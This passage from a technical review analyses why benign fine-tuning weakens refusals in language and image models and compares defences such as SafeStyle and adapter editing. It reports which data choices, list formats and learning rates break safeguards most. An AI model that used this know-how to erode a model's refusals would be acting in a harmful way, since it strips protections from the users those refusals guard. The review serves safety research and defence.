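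$$-b - c\,a\,b$$

Increasing $b$ always helps with the task. Increasing $a$ doesn't help at first, but it begins to once $b$ has grown. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = cb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 1 + ca$$

At the start $b$ is zero, so $a$ doesn't move. Soon $b \approx t$, which makes $a \approx ct^2/2$ and the safety loss about $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$.

Suppose instead that the user's loss is $-b - \varepsilon a$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a small number rather than the noise. Training on the task now changes $a$ directly from the first step, so $a = \varepsilon t$ and the safety loss is $\lambda\varepsilon^2t^2/2$. With $\lambda = 100$, $c = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two cases compare as follows.

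| Training time | Safety loss from coupling | Safety loss from direct overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen under coupling and by four under direct overlap. Someone who checked the coupled model at 0.5 would see almost nothing wrong. A defence that inspects only the initial gradient would find nothing to remove. One that removed the movement along $a$ throughout training would work in this example.

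### What the fourth-power law leaves out

Springer and colleagues describe the decline as inevitable once the three conditions hold, but their proof has a gap. The loss it guarantees is a term in $t^4$ minus an error that may be as large as a multiple of $t^3$. For short times $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, and at $t = 0.1$ it is ten times as large. The bound therefore allows zero safety loss in the early phase that the law describes.

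A small change to the example shows what the error term can conceal. Let the safety loss be

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(a - \tfrac{c}{2}b^2\right)^2$$

This loss has the same curvature at the starting point as before, and all three conditions still hold. But the valley of low safety loss now bends as $b$ grows, following the path that training takes, so the safety loss at $t = 2$ is about 0.01 instead of 8. Refusals weaken only if the weights turn away from the valley faster than the valley bends.

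The paper's appendix accounts for this rotation by requiring the coupling to be stronger than the rotation. The main text calls the correction minor, but it grows as $t^2$, as fast as the drift itself, so it isn't guaranteed to be small. Any direct overlap further narrows the range where the law holds, because it causes more loss than coupling at first. In the two-coordinate example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss from coupling becomes larger only after $t = 1$.

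Other assumptions matter less. The main proofs assume the released model already meets its developer's safety goals perfectly. No real model does, but an appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one. The proofs also treat training as a smooth, continuous process, whereas real runs take a limited number of noisy steps, usually with the Adam optimizer.

### How the curvature theory fares against experiments

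Springer and colleagues tested only some parts of the theory. They estimated the Fisher information matrix of two small chat models from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature, as the concentration condition requires. They didn't measure the coupling, which they say still takes too much computation. They also didn't plot the safety loss against training time to check for the predicted fourth-power relationship.

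Their main experiment used an overlap score, which multiplies a finished weight update by the Fisher matrix on both sides:

$$\text{overlap} = \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

A large score means the update moved far along the sensitive directions. Both models were fine-tuned on seven datasets, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
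|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
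| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

After full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it missed the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier team had selected because training on them breaks safety. With LoRA adapters, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which the original model's Fisher matrix doesn't describe. This gap is serious because most customizers use adapters.

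The positive result doesn't show which of the two routes the weights took into the sensitive directions. The score is calculated from the finished update, so it is high whether the weights moved there directly or bent towards those directions later. For the same reason, it can't be used to warn a user before training, although the paper presents it as a way to do so. The positive result also comes from training on bad medical advice, which isn't benign data. On the three benign datasets, the Llama model with an adapter stayed near its original harmfulness score, and on two of them it scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

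The timing of the damage seems to favour direct overlap. A fourth-power law predicts that damage starts slowly and then accelerates rapidly, but unsafe pictures rose fastest at the beginning of the Pokémon runs, and refusals weakened fastest at the start of one set of language-model runs by Cao and colleagues. These results don't refute the law, because it covers only early training, which may be over within a few steps in a real run. Harmful compliance is also a count of answers that cross a threshold, so it needn't rise in step with the safety loss.

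Other evidence favours a route that the initial gradient doesn't reveal. Guo and colleagues found that refusals collapsed even when they trained on the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The conflict was low but not zero, so a small direct overlap may still have contributed.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

In both theories, a safeguard depends on a limited set of directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) turns this into a test for language models. If a task is compatible with safety, most of the movement it causes in the activations should be orthogonal to the refusal directions. Measured this way, the overlap looks real but modest. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which treats fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples as an attack, the updates lay 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. In a space with thousands of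 dimensions, that is still a small part of the update, but it can be enough to weaken safety if the safety loss is steep in that direction.

Researchers disagree about how many such directions exist. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists several later challenges to that finding, including proposals for a cone with several dimensions, safety directions at right angles to one another, and a representation too spread out for a single direction to capture.

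In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute that safety has directions of its own. They worked with five Llama and Qwen models whose base and aligned chat versions are both public. They subtracted the base weights from the chat weights to get the alignment update, then used singular value decomposition to split the update to each weight matrix into directions ordered by size. They treated the largest ones as the candidate safety directions.

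Researchers fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the candidate directions. Both kinds of update had about the same share along these directions as along random ones. But the share along the candidate directions had more effect than an equal share along random ones, making the mathematics updates more useful and the harmful updates more harmful. Any change along the candidate directions seems to alter the model's behaviour strongly.

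The researchers then trained on a mixture of one part harmful answers to four parts mathematics and removed the components along the candidate directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical skill more than removing random directions did, without reducing harmfulness any further.

Finally they compared whole updates. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the dominant directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions in each, the overlap is

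$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The overlap score is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict. In the main comparison, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own region of the weights, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because one builds refusals and the other destroys them. When Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the alignment update with one from training a base model only on safe answers, the new update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

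Under the strong reading of premise 3, customization may then weaken refusals because it relies on the same few influential directions as safety training, and training that avoided those directions would also teach the model less. This would explain why data unrelated to safety can do damage, but not why mathematics problems usually do so much less damage than general instructions.

However, the evidence doesn't quite show that safety has no directions of its own. Alignment training teaches a base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse, and training on safe answers also teaches it to answer questions in general, so both kinds of update will share directions with mathematics training. Ordering directions by size is also different from ordering them by their effect on refusals, and a tiny change could have the largest effect. The team's activation results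 have a similar weakness, because harmful and useful prompts produced activations in overlapping sets of directions, but two clouds of points can lie in the same plane and still be easy to separate with a line. The probe that Cao and colleagues fitted did separate the activations for harmful and useful prompts.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result: the gradients from different refusal examples lay in so few directions that a single example could nearly replace a whole batch. This fits the finding that a handful of examples can restore lost refusals, though it may partly be because refusals resemble one another and often begin with the same words. The two results are compatible because refusals can depend on a few directions that other abilities also use.

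There is less evidence of this kind for image models. Li and colleagues, who customized erased models on four pictures of a dog, studied attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. They fine-tuned an unmodified Stable Diffusion model on unrelated concepts with three customization methods and ranked the heads by how little their outputs changed in direction and strength. When they erased a concept and then customized the model, the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to the original model than other heads did. They interpret this as a sign that customization preserves and reuses these heads, so an erasure stored in them is easily undone. But heads that hardly change under any training may also have changed less during the erasure, which would also explain why they ended up closer to the original.

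### Sharp or flat

The curvature theory depends on the safety loss being steep. In the two-coordinate example, the loss is proportional to $\lambda$, so lowering the curvature from 100 to 1 would reduce the safety loss at $t = 2$ from 8 to 0.08. Guo and colleagues measured a roughly hundredfold drop in curvature after extra refusal training. If the theory held as stated, this drop should have made their models far more resistant to fine-tuning, but the models still lost most of their refusals after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

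Both teams found that a few directions hold much of the curvature, so their measurements of concentration are consistent. Springer and colleagues didn't compare the curvature's absolute size before and after safety training. A loss can be flat overall and still curve more in a few directions than in the others.

The failure of the flattened models is harder to explain, and the likeliest reason is that curvature at the starting point says little about what lies further away. Suppose a model chooses only between refusing and complying, and let $z$ be the margin by which refusal scores higher. The loss for refusing is

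$$\log(1 + e^{-z})$$

At a margin of $z = 5$, the model refuses 99.3 percent of the time, and the slope and curvature of the loss are both below 0.01. If fine-tuning moves the margin to $-2$, the model refuses only 12 percent of the time and the loss is 2.13. An estimate from the slope and curvature at $z = 5$ would have predicted a loss of 0.22, because the loss is nearly flat there and steepens as the margin falls.

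On this view, extra refusal training makes a model's refusals less sensitive to small weight changes, but it doesn't greatly increase the size of the change needed to break them, at least relative to an ordinary fine-tuning update.

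## Whether the data or the optimizer settings are to blame

Fine-tuning on Alpaca left one team's Llama model refusing nearly everything and cost another team's most of its refusals. Researchers have proposed three explanations that might account for such differences, and each makes its own prediction:

- If particular examples in the data cause the damage, leaving them out should protect refusals.
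- If the training settings cause it, the same data should do little harm when the optimizer takes smaller, smoother steps.
- If the behaviour being taught causes it, data should do harm only when they train a model to answer things it would otherwise have refused.

### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can weaken refusals as much as fine-tuning on 100 harmful ones. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no fully harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, and removed openly harmful entries from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They ranked the remaining examples by how closely they resembled a few harmful ones, either in the model's activations or in the gradients they produced. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, averaged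 over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| The whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8 percent.

The gradient ranking relies on a simple approximation. If the model takes one training step on an example $z$, its loss on another example $z'$ falls by about

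$$\alpha\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. When $z'$ is a harmful answer and the product is positive, training on $z$ makes that harmful answer more likely. This is overlap measured one example at a time.

Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic, such as five ways to stay motivated or the sum of 2 and 6. To test whether the format itself mattered, He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists. Compliance with harmful requests after training rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. They suggest that such data lead the model to open its response with "1." instead of an apology. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that refusals weaken most when a harmful request matches the trained style.

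However, resemblance to harmful examples was a poor predictor on its own. When the researchers ranked Alpaca only by gradient similarity to harmful answers, the 100 least similar examples produced 53.1 percent compliance and the 100 most similar produced 46.6 percent. For Dolly, the figures were 47.9 and 4.9 percent. The ranking worked only after they subtracted each example's similarity to safe responses to the same harmful requests. With that correction, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced 3.8 percent compliance.

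The subtraction largely removes the topic of the requests and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. The score that worked therefore measures how strongly an example pushes the model from refusing towards complying, which is not quite the same as how closely the example resembles harmful data.

Gradient similarity does not explain all of the damage. Random Alpaca examples had a slightly negative similarity to the harmful examples, about −0.04, so a first training step on them should have made harmful answers less likely. Training on them still raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 13 percent.

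More recent methods also look for examples that move the model in a harmful direction. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model's activations along a "compliance direction". *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that damage tracked the weights' accumulated drift along a "danger" direction, so it compares how far each example moves the weights along that direction and along a "safety" direction. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), examples with very different content produced similar updates. Its filter removed some data that a person reading the dataset would have little reason to suspect, such as failed attempts to run a software tool, arithmetic told as a story and direct coding tasks.

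### What happens without the risky examples

A few bad examples aren't the whole problem, and removing them isn't nearly enough to protect refusals. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, harmful compliance still reached 53 to 71 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. The choice of data does matter, since one of their two rankings reduced the damage by as much as 29 points.

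The same dataset can also be risky in one experiment and fairly safe in another. In experiments by He and colleagues, 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised compliance from zero to 41 percent. In most of the adapter runs by Cao and colleagues, GSM8K changed compliance by only a few points. Differences between the models may explain some of this. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected using Llama-2-7B raised compliance in the larger Llama-2-13B to 71.8 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for random examples. In Gemma-7B, from another developer, the two figures were closer, at 49.3 and 34.2 percent.

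### Similarity to the original safety data

The data used for safety tuning might matter as well as the user's data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose that refusals are more fragile when the two datasets resemble each other, because later training changes the same internal representations.

Large developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety tuning themselves. They trained Llama-2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safe responses to harmful prompts. They chose the safe responses most similar to the later task, the least similar, or a random set. The later task was Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives harmful compliance after the later training.

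| Model and number of safety examples | Later training | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
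| 13B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest figure in every row, which gives the idea some support. But in three of the four Alpaca rows, the random set did worse than the most similar one, which the idea doesn't predict. Most of the gaps are also small enough that they might come from the choice of random seed.

The largest gap in the table, 10.3 points for the 13B model on SAMSum, probably overstates the effect. Before the later training, the 13B models with the most similar safety data already complied about 6 points more often, on average, than those with the least similar data, so only the rest of the gap can reflect how well the refusals lasted.

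Similarity had much less influence than the later training. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B models started at about 7 percent and ended between 36 and 45 percent. The amount of safety data also mattered. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model ended at 32.3 percent with all 7,774 safety examples and 56.3 percent with 1,000 random ones, about the same as a model with no safety data (55.3 percent).

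Hsiung and colleagues also trained on unusually uniform data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and took 100 examples from one of them, which gave 56.3 percent compliance, compared with 40.7 percent for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. They conclude that a narrow dataset makes a model overfit and lose its refusals. However, the cluster they chose consisted of lists, a format He and colleagues had already found risky, so either the narrowness or the format could explain the result.

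### Smaller and smoother steps

In the strongest challenge to the data explanation, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause most of the loss of safety. This is a different team from the one behind the Pokémon experiments. Starting from the settings Qi and colleagues had used, they tried lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before taking a step). They also tested averaging the weights during training.

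The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured harmful compliance by searching for refusal phrases. MT-Bench is a general test of conversation and instruction-following, scored here from 1 to 10 by GPT-4o.

| Training data | Measure | Default settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmful compliance (%) | 15.96 | 4.62 | 2.70 |
| Dolly | MT-Bench | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
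| Alpaca | Harmful compliance (%) | 18.46 | 8.08 | 3.08 |
| Alpaca | MT-Bench | 4.98 | 4.67 | 5.38 |

The improvement also appeared in Qwen2.5-3B trained on Dolly, where compliance was 63.5 percent with the default settings, 13.3 percent with tuned settings and 3.1 percent with averaging.

The learning rate had a large effect. At 0.00005, harmful compliance stayed high regardless of training length. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.6 to 8.6 percent with longer training. Guo and colleagues used the higher rate when they trained all the weights, as did He and colleagues for their Llama models, so some of the largest reported safety losses come from fairly high learning rates. OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned it at a peak rate one-fifth of the higher rate.

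Researchers who mainly blame the data have also found evidence that settings matter. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on outliers in benign datasets. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple remedy. Whether a defence works can also depend on the settings. *AsFT* (2025) found that two methods that mix safety examples into the training data limited harmfulness only within a narrow range of learning rates.

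### How the weight averaging works

The averaging method keeps a running average of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and updates it after each step:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current weights, and $\eta$ sets how much of the old average is kept at each update. The average starts at the released model, and the researchers think it retains that model's refusals.

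If the formula is taken literally, the released model's share of the average after $t$ steps is $\eta^t$. With $\eta = 0.25$, the value used for the 2.70 percent result, that share is less than 0.1 percent after only five steps.

Another possibility is that each training step starts from the averaged weights. If $s_t$ is the change that the optimizer makes, then $\theta_t = \bar\theta_{t-1} + s_t$, and the formula becomes

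$$\bar\theta_t = \bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,s_t$$

This only makes each step a quarter shorter. It's hard to see how either version could reduce harmful compliance from 16 to 2.7 percent.

A version that mixed the released model's weights back in after every step would be a better explanation. At $\eta = 0.25$ and with steps of constant size, the weights could then never move more than three step lengths from the released model. The paper describes applying momentum to the original parameters, which fits this reading, but its printed formula doesn't. Such a strong pull would protect refusals but also limit how much the model could learn.

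### Whether the model still learned its task

A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would keep all its refusals, so a safety result means little without evidence that the training worked. MT-Bench scores don't provide that evidence here, because the released Llama model could already follow instructions and could score well without learning anything from Dolly. Raising $\eta$ to 0.4 eliminated harmful compliance, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29, so stronger averaging seems to have reduced general ability too.

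The tuned settings also lowered the share of acceptable responses to harmless prompts that look like attempts to get around refusals, from 80.5 to 74.8 percent. With averaging, the share was 80.0 percent. On harmful prompts of the same kind, the Llama model complied 57.5 percent of the time with the default settings, 48.9 percent with the tuned settings and 37.3 percent with averaging. Kim and colleagues don't list the released models' rates, so it's unclear how much of the remaining compliance is due to fine-tuning.

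GSM8K is a better test because its answers are either right or wrong. In the experiments by He and colleagues, fine-tuning on the riskiest 100 problems raised Llama's accuracy from 18.4 to 21.0 percent, and harmful compliance afterward was 53.4 percent. With the safest 100, accuracy rose to 19.2 percent and harmful compliance was 19.4 percent. He and colleagues describe the accuracies as similar, but the safer problems produced less than a third of the improvement. These differences are so small that it's hard to tell whether the safer data were less useful.

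Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that some trade-off between safety and capability is unavoidable. They analyze two methods meant to preserve safety and find that the size of the trade-off depends on the similarity of the data and the shape of the safety loss, among other things. Better optimizer settings might therefore reduce the trade-off without removing it.

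### Why distance alone isn't enough

Kim and colleagues attribute their results to how far the weights move from the released model, with larger moves weakening refusals more. They found that harmful compliance rose with this distance. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level of 0.004 per weight, while general ability declined only slowly.

The noise experiment also suggests that the direction of the weight change matters. Across 7 billion weights, noise of that size adds up to a total distance of about 330, while the distances that Kim and colleagues plot for fine-tuned models reach only about 6. If both are ordinary straight-line distances in models of that size, fine-tuning weakens refusals at a far shorter distance than random noise does, as one would expect if training moves the weights along the directions that refusals depend on.

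The choice of data also mattered when the settings stayed the same. Kim and colleagues trained the same Llama model on ORCA, another general instruction dataset, and harmful compliance was zero with 15,000 examples and 0.19 percent with 50,000. ORCA was more similar to a set of safety data than Alpaca or Dolly was, the opposite of what Hsiung and colleagues would predict. But the two teams measured similarity differently, and even ORCA scored only 0.013 on a scale that runs to 1.

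ORCA's answers are detailed explanations by GPT-4, so they may be closer to what a chat model would have written. That would fit the earlier result that training a model on its own answers does much less damage.

Good settings may not be enough for models other than Llama-2. Kim and colleagues got only 3.7 percent compliance from a LoRA adapter on Llama-2, but when Cao and colleagues trained adapters on newer models, fine-tuning on Dolly usually weakened refusals. It isn't clear how often gentler settings would have prevented this. Fraser and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had generally not explored the effects of the learning rate and the optimizer.

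### Teaching a model to answer what it first refused

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions. Training a model to answer them teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, as harmful training data would. Wang and colleagues asked whether this lesson carries over to harmful requests.

Training on harmless questions that the model had tended to refuse weakened safety in all three models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean harm score on the 520 AdvBench requests was 2.82 out of 5 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful answers. Training on the Alpaca examples that rank highest by He and colleagues' method led to a score of only 1.59, a much weaker effect than in the original tests on Llama-2.

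Training the model to answer these questions weakened its refusals elsewhere only when two conditions were met. The model had to refuse many of the questions at first, so that training required a large change. The questions also had to lack a surface cue that set them apart, because with such a cue the model could learn a narrow exception and keep its other refusals. In one comparison, the model initially refused 91 percent of the questions in one dataset and 94 percent in another, which had such a cue. After training, it failed to refuse 69 percent of harmful requests in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

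Another experiment varied only the size of the change, using four datasets that had the same 100 answers but differed in the share of questions the model initially refused.

| Questions refused before training | Mean harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The score was 1.01 before training. Each result comes from a single run, but the steady rise makes chance a less likely explanation. The damage was also fairly specific to harmful requests, since a model trained on such data still refused ordinary instructions about as often as before.

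This explanation fits ordinary customization less well. The released Llama model refused only 3 percent of a sample of Alpaca instructions, so training on Alpaca gives it few refusals to unlearn. When Wang and colleagues mixed their examples with ordinary ones, most of the damage appeared only once their examples made up more than 70 percent of the data. Few users would have a dataset like that by accident. The explanation correctly predicts that Alpaca did little harm in Wang and colleagues' runs, but it doesn't explain why Alpaca did so much harm in others.

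A milder version of the theory might explain more. Training can make refusals less likely even on questions the model would have answered anyway, for instance by teaching it to open every response with a list. A user's dataset could then contain thousands of examples that each make refusal slightly less likely. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They also can't yet measure in advance whether a dataset contains a surface cue, so their theory is hard to apply to a new dataset.

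The researchers compared the weight update from their data with the updates from two sets of harmful training. Across the value matrices of attention, the similarity was 0.14 to the first harmful set and 0.30 to the second. A control with the same answers but ordinary questions scored 0.11 and 0.29, so the differences were tiny even though the models behaved very differently after training. Among the 5 percent of weights where the researchers' update differed most from the control, the gap was somewhat clearer for the first harmful set (0.13 versus 0.04) but still small for the second (0.23 versus 0.20). The evidence for a shared push away from refusal is therefore much stronger in the models' behaviour than in their weights.

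### Which explanations compete

Data, settings and behaviour can all contribute to the same process. If $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals and $L_{\text{user}}$ is the user's training loss, then, leaving curvature aside, the change in the safety loss over a run is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\alpha \sum_t \nabla L_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{user}}$$

with both gradients taken at step $t$. The settings determine the learning rate and the number of steps. The data determine the user's gradient. The behaviour that the data teach helps determine whether that gradient points away from refusing.

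In one small experiment, He and colleagues varied both the data and the settings. They trained for one pass on either the 100 examples their method ranked riskiest or the 100 it ranked safest, in batches of 10 or 20.

| Batch size | Riskiest examples | Safest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.8% | 23.5% |
| 20 | 48.8% | 7.3% |

Data and settings both mattered. The smaller batches meant twice as many steps, and they tripled harmful compliance even for the safest examples.

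The data explanation therefore adds detail to the shared mechanism by identifying which examples weaken the safeguard most. It is a competing explanation only in its strict form, which holds that a few bad examples do all the damage. The results with random and low-conflict examples are strong evidence against that strict form.

The optimizer settings explanation also fits the mechanism, because larger steps move the weights further in harmful directions. But it conflicts with the claim that ordinary customization inevitably destroys safeguards. Aggressive settings may also explain the Llama runs in which academic knowledge fell along with refusals.

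Wang and colleagues' control used the same loss, the same kind of update and the same answers, yet refusals barely weakened. Similar training methods alone therefore don't explain the damage. The later data must also push the model away from refusing, and for ordinary datasets like Alpaca it is still unclear where most of that push comes from.

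## Keeping safeguards through benign customization

People can protect safeguards without knowing exactly why fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse. A safeguard is persistent if it survives benign fine-tuning, and several groups can improve this persistence. Users, or companies that fine-tune models for them, can change the training process. Websites that host adapters can edit the files people upload, and developers can prepare a model before releasing it. Users know their own data best, but each of them has to make the effort. Developers have to act only once, though they must guess what users will do.

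### Adding refusals to the user's data

Users can lower the learning rate or filter out risky examples, but neither step puts anything in the loss that rewards keeping a safeguard. Mixing harmful requests with refusals into the training data does. The model then minimizes

$$L_{\text{user}} + \mu L_{\text{safe}}$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the refusals and $\mu$ depends on how many of them the user adds.

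Xiao and colleagues found that very few refusals are needed to preserve safety if the requests match the user's style. Their method, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples to 10,000 ordinary ones. It takes harmful instructions that another team had paired with refusals and rewrites the instructions in the style the user is training. For example, a law firm would add refusals of harmful requests that begin with "Create a legal document to". For a dataset with many styles, the method uses GPT-4o to work common style phrases from the data into the safety examples.

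The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on legal or poem instructions. Compliance is how often the model complied with harmful requests in the trained style. Quality is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer on harmless requests in that style, adjusted for length.

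| Defence | Legal: compliance | Legal: quality | Poem: compliance | Poem: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +56.7 | +19.7 | +39.4 | +16.8 |
| Ordinary safety examples | +9.6 | +17.3 | +16.6 | +16.9 |
| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the user's data | +8.6 | +17.0 | +22.4 | +17.1 |
| SafeStyle | −8.6 | +16.4 | −1.5 | +16.6 |
| Limits on the first tokens | −6.5 | +14.2 | +0.6 | +12.2 |
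| Frozen safety layers | +31.8 | +18.0 | +25.3 | +15.1 |
| Safety instruction at the time of use | +31.0 | +19.6 | +11.2 | +16.3 |

SafeStyle left the model slightly safer than it was before training. It reduced the quality gain by about 3 points for legal documents and by almost nothing for poems. Across three models and eight datasets, it had the best safety result in 23 of 24 comparisons and ranked around the middle for quality.

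Matching the style matters most when the user's data are uniform. On Dolly, which has many styles, the Llama model's compliance rose by 41.6 points without a defence, but fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. A user with varied data can therefore get most of the benefit without matching the style.

SafeStyle partly works by adding new safety training, since compliance often ended below the released model's level. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-3B trained on Shakespearean English, where SafeStyle cut compliance by 50.5 points. Quality rose by only 6.5 points, compared with 12.2 without a defence. The quality test uses ordinary instructions, so it wouldn't show whether a model had also started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

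### Restricting what training can change

Other defences limit the model's update instead of changing the training data. Refusals usually begin in the first few words, so one method penalizes changes to the probabilities of a response's first tokens. It held compliance nearly steady in most of the tests by Xiao and colleagues, but it was one of the defences that most reduced the gains in quality. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on legal instructions, compliance rose by 2.3 points instead of 70.5, and quality rose by 11.5 points instead of 29.1. Quality may have improved less because a style also shows in the opening words. The method failed in one case. When Gemma-3-12B was trained on Shakespearean English, compliance rose by 26.7 points, compared with 16.0 without any defence.

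Freezing the layers thought to matter for safety did much less, roughly halving the damage from legal training in the Llama model but making almost no difference in Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning mostly changes the feed-forward parts of late layers, which help turn internal signals into a response. If the frozen layers come earlier, they may still detect that a request is harmful while the later layers learn to answer it.

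A more precise restriction removes only the part of each update that lies along the safety directions. If $g$ is the user's gradient and $P$ keeps the component along those directions, training uses

$$g' = g - Pg$$

This works only if someone has found the right directions and they stay right as the weights change. It can also make the model worse at the user's task, since removing dominant directions reduced mathematical skill along with harmfulness in experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues.

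Springer and colleagues object that such methods protect only the initial safety directions, while training can bend towards directions that were safe to ignore at the start. The objection is serious for projections calculated once, before training, but they go too far in extending it to all existing defences. Mixing in refusals recalculates the safety gradient from the current weights whenever a refusal comes up in training, so the correction grows as the weights drift. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding 0.05 times the safety loss to the user's loss would reduce the safety loss at $t = 2$ from 8 to about 0.26. The user's loss would still pull the weights in the unsafe direction, but the refusals would stop them from going far.

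### Editing adapters on a sharing site

Many people customize image models with adapters that strangers uploaded to sites such as Civitai. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the site edit each adapter before publishing it. The adapter's creator, who may have trained it on their own portraits, names the content it should not help produce. The site doesn't have the training pictures, so the method uses only the adapter's weights.

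Let $\Delta W$ be the uploaded update to a cross-attention matrix and $\Delta\hat W$ the edited one. With the adapter at full strength, the method minimizes

$$\lVert (W_0 + \Delta\hat W)\,c_t - (W_0 + \Delta W)\,c \rVert^2 + \eta\,\lVert \Delta\hat W - \Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here $c_t$ is the text vector of the unwanted concept, and $c$ is the vector of a safe alternative, such as an opposite or an empty prompt. The first term makes the unwanted concept produce the safe alternative's output, much as UCE does, and the second keeps the edit small. A language model supplies synonyms so the edit covers related wording. The method also trains against small worst-case changes to the weights, then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank. Editing takes about 14 seconds per adapter.

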